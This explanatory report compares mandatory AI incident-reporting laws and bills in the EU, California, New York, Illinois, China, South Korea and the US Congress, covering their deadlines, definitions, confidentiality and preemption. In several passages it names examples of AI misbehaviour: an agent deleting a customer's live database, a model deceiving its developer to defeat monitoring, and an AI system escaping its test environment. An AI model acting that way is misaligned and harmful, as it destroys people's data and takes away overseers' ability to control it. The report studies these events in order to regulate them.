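# Mandatory incident reporting by developers of high-impact AI: deadlines, remedial orders and penalties

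## How an incident report leads to a remedy or a penalty

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty on companies to tell a public authority when one of their products causes serious harm or, in some cases, nearly does. Airlines, medical device makers and nuclear plant operators have long had such duties, and the European Union, California and New York have now written similar laws for AI developers. A covered developer is a company bound by one of these laws, usually because of the computing power it used in training, its revenue, or what customers use its system for. "High-impact AI" here means the systems these laws classify as high-risk, frontier or systemic-risk. A reportable incident is an event that meets the legal definition of a "serious incident" in the EU or a "critical safety incident" in California and New York.

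An incident report gives an authority the facts it needs to order a remedy and, sometimes, impose a penalty. The steps are detection, the decision that the event is reportable, a first notice, follow-up reports, triage by the authority, investigation, a remedy and perhaps a penalty. The company largely controls the first four, so the authority usually starts with whatever the company chose to record and send.

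### From detection to penalty

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets out the procedure for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The provider developed the software, the deployer is the employer using it, and the market surveillance authority is the national regulator.

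Someone must notice an incident before anyone can report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how large AI providers screen inputs and outputs with automatic filters, pass flagged exchanges to slower, more thorough classifiers, and periodically review stored logs. These monitors miss a good deal. In a study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Hiring bias is probably harder for a filter to catch than a service failure, because each rejection looks ordinary on its own. The employer may well notice the bias first, and under the draft guidance it must then inform the provider within 24 hours, and the authorities too.

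The provider now compares the facts with the legal definition. The fact that creates the duty to report is called the trigger. In the Commission's reading, a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The Commission also counts indirect causes, so software that slants a shortlist is still a cause when a human recruiter makes the final choice from it. Each deadline runs from a moment called the clock start, which under Article 73 is when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident.

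For an incident of this kind, the provider has at most 15 days to send a first notice, which may be incomplete. Fuller reports follow, an arrangement called staged reporting. Meanwhile the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has told the authority. Overwriting training data or editing log files would count as such an alteration, and an engineer who retrains the model before the authority is told may be destroying evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that nothing in the statute specifically requires the provider of an AI system to report the result of its investigation. The Commission's draft template partly fills this gap, since it leaves root causes to a final report.

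The authority then sorts the reports, deciding which need action and who else should see them. In the recruitment case, it informs the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights law. It must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. Nobody has settled how to do this sorting well. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count it among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put the state's law into practice.

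The authority investigates to test the company's account and find the cause. It may then issue a remedial order, which is a binding instruction to fix, restrict, suspend, withdraw or recall the product. Sometimes the company instead agrees to the terms in a consent order that the regulator can enforce. These steps can overlap, because Article 73 gives the market surveillance authority only seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and few investigations finish in a week. The employer might have to stop using the software long before anyone knows why it discriminated. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents, and the Act gives it more latitude. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Commission has discretion over intervention for these models.

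A penalty is a separate decision. Regulators commonly begin with advice and correction and move to orders, fines, suspension or prosecution if those fail, a progression known as escalation. The penalty can be for the underlying breach or for the failure to report it. A company may therefore be penalized for selling discriminatory software even if it reported on time, or for failing to report a death even if its software broke no rule.

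### Incidents, near misses, defects and non-compliance

Four things can start this procedure, depending on the law. An imaginary AI agent that writes and runs code for business customers can illustrate all four.

- **Incident:** the agent deletes a customer's live database and the customer loses its records.
- **Near miss:** the agent issues the same command, but the customer's access controls happen to block it.
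- **Product defect:** the agent cannot reliably tell a test database from a live one, whether or not anybody has yet suffered for it.
- **Non-compliance:** the developer releases the agent without publishing a safety document that the law requires. Nobody is hurt, and the agent may work perfectly. A developer's notice of such a breach is a non-compliance report.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, place the first three on a scale of how far a risk has progressed. The scale starts with a hazard, a condition in the system that enables it to cause harm. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the developer exposes it to an environment where harm could occur, for example by releasing the agent to customers. Near misses and harm events come next. Hazards and situations are conditions rather than events, which affects who can find them.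 An event can be noticed through its effects or near-effects, but a defect that has not yet caused one is found only through deliberate testing, mostly by the developer and outside experts.

The EU definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has occurred, so the blocked deletion would normally fall outside it. California's definition also covers some events that have not yet caused harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Non-compliance can also be an incident in itself, since the EU definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission would limit this to significant interference on a large scale. The Commission treats an unexpected drop in accuracy as a malfunction, but it has to be reported only if it leads to one of the serious harms on the list.

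### Three aims that pull apart

Legislators want incident reporting to provide early warning, learning across an industry, and accountability. Early warning lets an authority see a dangerous pattern in time to act, so reports must arrive quickly but can contain mistakes. Learning means that other developers fix the same weakness before it hurts their own customers. This requires candid detail about causes, and reports of near misses as well as disasters, because near misses are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Accountability means that a company answers for what happened, which requires naming the company, usually with some publicity, and the possibility of a sanction.

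An engineer might write in a follow-up report that the team had seen the same fault in March and postponed the fix. That may be the most useful sentence in the report for other developers, but it is also evidence of negligence for a regulator or plaintiff, so the company's lawyers will want to remove it. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from use in court. Companies that fear litigation may also record less in the first place, which leaves little to include even in a compulsory report.

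US aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. Pilots and other staff can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), handed to the space agency NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Leniency evidently does not fully explain this participation, because when US railways copied the model, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

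Evidence also supports using incident reports for accountability. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints in US states by an average of 10.1%. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, but the figure does not establish it.

Wei and Heim conclude that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice, and that a government wanting both may need two systems. Article 73 is nonetheless meant to serve both. The Commission lists its objectives as early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures and public trust. California's law leans more towards learning, at least by government. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Learning and accountability conflict most when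 reporting is voluntary, because a company that could be fined over what it reports can choose not to report. A legal duty allows penalties for failing to report as well, but these encourage reporting only if the authority has some chance of discovering unreported incidents.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim's study breaks such systems down into seven dimensions. The examples in the table come from the industries they reviewed.

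| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | NASA's aviation system serves learning; the FAA's public hotline serves accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Most systems do not take both safety and rights incidents |
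| How far the risk has progressed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Some nuclear and aviation systems accept defects as well as incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Device makers under a legal duty send an estimated 90% of reports in the US drug regulator's central database |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Compulsory reports from companies are mostly open or confidential |
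| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | The international nuclear agency shares reports among governments; the US nuclear regulator can also act on them |

Wei and Heim chose the industries from 22 candidates found in earlier articles on safety-critical fields. They kept those with public and well-documented reporting systems, at least two kinds of reporting party, and a main purpose other than emergency response. This left nine: nuclear power, civil aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They excluded the car industry, among others. For seven of the nine, they classified individual reporting systems along the seven dimensions and looked for common practices. Reporting in workplaces and hospitals is too decentralised to classify this way, so for those two they relied on published research.

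This method shows which designs exist and which features tend to go together, but not how much harm a given design prevents. Wei and Heim used American cases and say they did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. Their framework still helps classify the AI laws. Article 73 requires a named company to report serious harm to a regulator with power to act, which puts it near the accountability end on most of the seven dimensions. Near misses, and reports from people without a legal duty to report, need another channel.

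### Why the duty falls on developers

Developers hold most of the evidence. To reconstruct what an AI agent did, an investigator needs a record of what the user asked, what the agent then did, and what permissions it had at the time. To decide whether somebody was careless, the investigator also needs internal papers showing the known risks, the safeguards the company thought it had, and who approved the release. Sidhu and colleagues list both kinds of record as necessary for finding a cause, and an authority has neither until the company hands them over. The developer is often also the only party able to change the model, in which case a warning that doesn't reach the developer can't lead to a repair.

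Companies tend to learn of problems before governments do. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Most developers of general-purpose models also run the service that people use, so they are both manufacturer and service provider. But when another firm builds a product on the model, evidence of problems may be scattered among cloud companies, that firm and its customers, and no single party sees all of it.

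The same position gives a developer reasons not to report incidents. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that a report can damage the company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and reveal trade secrets, and that the company may suffer these harms while its competitors report nothing. They also warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

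When the US road safety regulator investigated possible defects under unclear disclosure rules, car makers denied that the defects existed, gave confusing answers, or argued that the problem had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled its vehicles for the fault the regulator had identified.

Kolt and colleagues propose both protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They would also remove the developer's name from reports that go to competitors, but give the government the full version. That would keep some of the confidentiality that learning depends on, but it would not reduce developers' fear of the regulator.

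## Which laws require AI developers to report

Developers of the most capable AI models must already report serious incidents in California and the European Union. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has postponed a second duty, which covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, until December 2027 at the earliest. China requires companies that run networks, including AI companies, to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. South Korea regulates "high-impact AI" but sets no deadline for reporting incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would replace the state duties with a national one.

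### California, New York and Illinois

The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. In California and New York, all frontier developers must report incidents, even those with no revenue. New York took the computing and revenue thresholds from California when it amended its law, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois kept closely to them, according to another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

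California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. They report to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

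California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows a brief report. The report must include the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to, so California has no staged reporting, and investigators will usually have to ask for the cause.

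Members of the public can report too. Cal OES's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where they and developers can file confidentially. The agency must review every developer's report, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could give the agency some warning before an incident, although the developer decides what its assessment covers.

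New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a much shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also report it to the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. As Wiley points out, the developer must still report to the new office within 72 hours. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident, so New York could introduce staged reporting without another statute.

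Illinois became the third state to require incident reporting when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Its deadlines match New York's. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* includes a statement from the bill's sponsor that also gives a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents.

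SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its obligations start later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that "certain obligations", including a yearly outside audit, start in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that "many" substantive obligations start then. A developer would be prudent to have its incident reporting ready by 1 January 2027.

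### Who may read a report to a state

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain one with a records request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The statute also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to reports about internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. That requirement does not mention other incident reports.

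Other developers learn very little from this arrangement. From 1 January 2027, the agency must produce a yearly report for the legislature and governor with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models above the threshold, so a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the developer. The agency may therefore have to leave out details that others could learn from.

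New York similarly restricts access to the internal-use summaries. Its office may share incident reports with other government agencies, including the state attorney general, who enforces the law. The office's anonymized yearly reports begin in January 2028, and it can use them to recommend changes to the Act.

In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report directly and, according to Latham & Watkins, is the only official who can enforce the law. Because developers know they are reporting to the office that could sue them, the Illinois system is the most clearly aimed at accountability, but their first notices may also be more guarded. A New York developer faces the same risk indirectly, since the office that receives its reports can pass them on.

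### The European Union's two duties

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the AI Office of any serious incident and, where appropriate, tell national authorities as well. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so some developers must report in the EU but not in California. The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained enforcement powers a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

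Article 55 sets no number of days and requires only that the provider report "without undue delay". The numbers come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under Commitment 9, a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends its first report within a period that depends on the harm:

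- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still report without undue delay, but it has to justify its own interpretation of "undue delay".

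Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, whatever the size of the underlying model, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and lifts. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems,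 so its reporting duty should in practice start on the same dates. Until then, the provider of the biased recruitment software in the Commission's example would not have to report harm to applicants under Article 73.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in both kinds of report, but leaves them free to exchange information with one another and issue public warnings. A report to one authority is therefore likely to reach others.

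### "High-impact AI" in South Korea, Canada and the US Senate

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and is the main law in force that uses the term "high-impact AI". The term covers systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions. Companies offering such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures.

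The Act does not require companies to notify the government of each incident by a fixed deadline. The closest requirement applies to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by government decree. They must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must submit the results of their risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can learn from these results how a company prepares for incidents, but it may not hear promptly when one happens.

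Canada came closer to a true duty to report incidents. In June 2022, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27. The act would have required the person responsible for a "high-impact system" to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Because the duty included likely harm, it would have covered some near misses. Few companies could tell whether AIDA would bind them, because it left the meaning of "high-impact" largely to later regulations. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

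The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023 (AIRIA, S.3312), a US Senate bill, used "high-impact" for systems that make decisions about a person's access to things such as housing, jobs or credit. It would have required companies deploying these systems to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards. An authority can use routine reports like these to check a company's safety plans, but not to respond to an emergency. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

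"High-impact" covers different companies from the newer American laws. In South Korea, Canada and the Senate bill, the term depended mostly on what a system was used for, as "high-risk" does in the EU. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply according to the computing power used in training. A hospital's diagnostic software could therefore be high-impact in South Korea but fall outside all three state laws, which can cover a frontier model that its developer has never released.

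### Chinese rules that reach AI developers

China has no general law on AI incidents, but two sets of rules apply to AI companies. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and bind network operators, a category broad enough to include any company offering an online AI service. Ordinary operators must report incidents above a certain severity to the provincial cyberspace regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure must report them to their sector's regulator and the police within one hour.

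These periods are far shorter than those in any of the Western AI laws. They apply to events that damage networks, information systems or data, whether the cause is an attack, a flaw or a fault. An AI agent that broke into its developer's servers could trigger the reporting duty, but a chatbot whose medical advice injured a user probably would not.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report people who use the service for illegal activities. The Measures set no deadline in hours, and they mainly regulate content, so they would cover only some of the events that count as safety incidents elsewhere.

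### Bills in the US Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which included the first draft of a national reporting duty. Developers would have had 15 days to report an incident, as in California. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Act also dealt with workforce training, AI literacy and international standards.

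In July the two representatives introduced the frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which cuts the reporting period to 72 hours. An AI system had just escaped its developer's test environment, and Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the escape as an incident that should not stay "behind closed doors". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the shorter period "probably a good call" after that week's events.

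The bill uses the states' 10²⁶ threshold and applies the incident duty to every developer above it. Two higher tiers carry extra obligations:

- **Large:** revenue above $50 million and spending of $1 billion or more on AI development over the previous 36 months
- **Very large:** revenue above $5 billion and such spending of $10 billion or more over the same period

The spending test captures well-funded laboratories that sell little. A company that had taken in $60 million over three years while spending $1 billion on AI would be "large" under FRONTIER but not in California, New York or Illinois. Coverage could shrink over time because a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

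Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days from enactment to set up a confidential channel for developers and the public. The reports would have to include information similar to what California requires, and the Under Secretary could ask for more. Only staff with a specific need to know could see the reports, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Congress and the President would receive anonymized summaries every year from January 2028.

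The bill exempts reports by its licensed outside assessors from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but it has no matching exemption for incident reports. To keep those confidential, a developer would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. California's statute settles this point.

The emergency provision also needs work. It requires a developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordinary 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the emergency provision. Read literally, this exception might allow a developer to report the most dangerous incidents only to law enforcement, and not to the one federal office set up to understand them. Explicitly requiring both reports, as New York does, would easily fix this.

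FRONTIER is still only a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to its Energy and Commerce and its Science, Space, and Technology committees the same day. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the six who introduced it, was pushing in late August for a committee vote in September and for new wording on keeping models contained. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the referrals as the latest actions. If the bill does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

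A rival House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would have the Secretary of Commerce consult experts, set thresholds based on capability or other measures, and designate the developers that must report, instead of using a fixed computing threshold. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a duty to report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, so a developer might have to report a hazard found in testing before anything had gone wrong. Designation could keep up with smaller but more capable models, but no one would be sure who is covered until the department finished its rules.

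### What happens when several laws apply

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its AI agent, acting without human oversight, has carried out a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage in the US and Europe. The developer would have to report to New York's office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to both Illinois recipients by the same time if the Illinois reporting duty has taken effect. If it has signed the Code of Practice, its first report to the AI Office would be due by Saturday 6 March, or by Wednesday if the attack seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California's deadline would be 16 March. Up to five offices would receive reports written at different times and with different amounts of information, and the developer's lawyers would worry about discrepancies between them.

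California and New York each have a way to reduce this duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal standard must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require developers to report to California. If a developer declares to the agency that it intends to use the designated standard, meeting that standard counts as meeting the state's.

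A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The state could therefore enforce federal guidance that was not itself binding. The agency must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, for example because Congress weakens it. New York's office can similarly designate federal rules for certain reporting duties, and developers must notify the office if they intend to rely on one.

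FRONTIER would preempt, or override, some state and local laws. Section 9 would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing requirements that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The word "new" could still cause litigation, because California might argue that a duty in force since January 2026 was not new. FRONTIER's preemption has no end date, whereas the earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

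States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. For instance, a state could require an employer to report discrimination by its recruitment software. State attorneys general who had opted in could also bring cases under the federal law.

The preemption is nonetheless broader than the federal duty that would replace the state laws. FRONTIER requires reports only from developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, but its preemption clause on incident reporting covers all "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only those involving frontier models. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, so a state could not require incident reports from the maker of a smaller model, even though no federal law would require them either. The sponsors describe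 the clause as matching what the Act regulates, so they may not have intended this gap, but a court could enforce the text as written.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors defend preemption as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One report on one deadline would be easier to file during an emergency. But if the act passed without section 9, California and New York could achieve much the same by designating it, since its 72-hour period is as short as New York's and much shorter than California's. The states could then still step in if federal enforcement failed. Preemption would spare developers the uncertainty of whether each state would make the designation and leave it in place. Neither approach affects the EU, so a company operating in both the US and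 the EU would still file at least two reports.

### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar authority if life is in danger | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | The agency, which may share it within government; exempt from public records requests |
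| New York RAISE Act | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or similar authority as well if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | In force from 1 January 2027 | The office, which may share it with other agencies, including the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, on closely similar definitions | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for the most urgent incidents | In force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Both recipients, including the official who enforces the law |
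| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | EU and national authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | As for Article 55 |
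| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for individual incidents; risk management results only | In force since 22 January 2026 | The ministry |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators, including AI services | Provincial cyberspace regulator; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force since 1 November 2025 | Government authorities |
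| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Relevant authorities | No fixed number of hours | In force since 15 August 2023 | Government authorities |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement if life is in danger | 72 hours (15 days in the earlier draft); 24 hours if life is in danger | In House committees at the last recorded action | Staff with a need to know; state attorneys general who opt in |
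| Canada, AIDA | Those responsible for high-impact systems | The minister | "As soon as feasible" | Lapsed in January 2025 | Never settled in regulations |
| US Senate AIRIA bill (S.3312) | Companies deploying high-impact systems | Commerce Department | Before deployment, then yearly | Expired in January 2025 | Never took effect |

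## Deciding whether an event must be reported

Most of the events that developers must report to California or New York involve a death or an injury. The FRONTIER bill would also require them to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, even if no one has been harmed yet. The EU's definition for high-risk systems does require harm, but much less of it can be enough, such as one patient's longer stay in hospital.

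### The definitions side by side

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), sets them out in full. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four. The U.S. House bill FRONTIER keeps them but drops the injury requirement from two. Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act instead lists harms and covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of them.

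| Element | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER bill | AI Act, Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results | Yes, without any harm | Only if a harm listed below results |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes, without any harm | Only if a harm listed below results |
| Catastrophe: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Harm must have happened | Harm must have happened | No such threshold; the smaller harms below are enough |
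| Model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | Yes, without any harm, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 | Only if a harm listed below results |
| Death of one person, or serious harm to one person's health | Only as part of an element above | Only as part of an element above | Harm must have happened |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Only as part of an element above | Only as part of an element above | Must have happened, and be serious and irreversible |
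| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Not covered | Not covered | Breach must have happened |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Only as part of an element above | Only as part of an element above | Harm must have happened |

In the American texts, a catastrophe counts only if the model contributed to it in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

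The thresholds for injury and property damage are oddly mismatched. Any bodily injury is enough to require a report when a developer loses control of a model, but property damage without injury counts only above $1 billion. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of customers' data. Neither state requires a report if nobody is hurt and the agent has not deceived its developer, but both require one if the agent also makes a warehouse robot break a worker's wrist.

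An earlier version of California's bill would have covered the lost data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the July 2025 version, which would have required developers to report loss of control that damaged property, theft of weights even if it caused no harm, and deception even if it did not show a higher catastrophic risk. By September, legislators had limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", one of several changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. The injury requirement is therefore a political compromise, which New York then adopted.

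The compromise also weakened California's 24-hour emergency notice, which applies only to critical safety incidents. The theft of model weights counts as one only once it has led to a death or injury, so the 24-hour duty would not yet apply if thieves were about to use a stolen model to release a pathogen. New York's law has the same gap. FRONTIER avoids it by treating the theft itself as an incident.

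### How much harm counts in the EU

The Commission issued its draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance still appears to be a draft. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, calls the accompanying template "proposed" on a page that already reflects the postponement of the reporting duty.

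Under the European Commission's draft, serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, a temporary impairment of a body function, and a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay. It also includes psychological illness that keeps a person from significant daily activities. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, so a ruined machine worth a few thousand euros could qualify.

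The test for infrastructure is stricter because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can reconstruct. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is irreversible should send an initial report.

Even an event that meets the definition may not require a full report under Article 73. Under the AI Act, makers of AI medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law already requires them to report injuries. The Commission applies the same limit to AI that helps run water, electricity and other critical infrastructure, where operators already report disruptions under cybersecurity and resilience laws. If an AI system that rations electricity during shortages systematically cut off low-income areas, its provider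 would report the discrimination under the Act. A blackout that involved no discrimination would be reported to other authorities.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticized many terms in Article 3(49) as vague or undefined. The draft's examples address part of this criticism, but a provider must still judge how large a breach of rights has to be to count as "large scale".

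### Actual harm or a dangerous event

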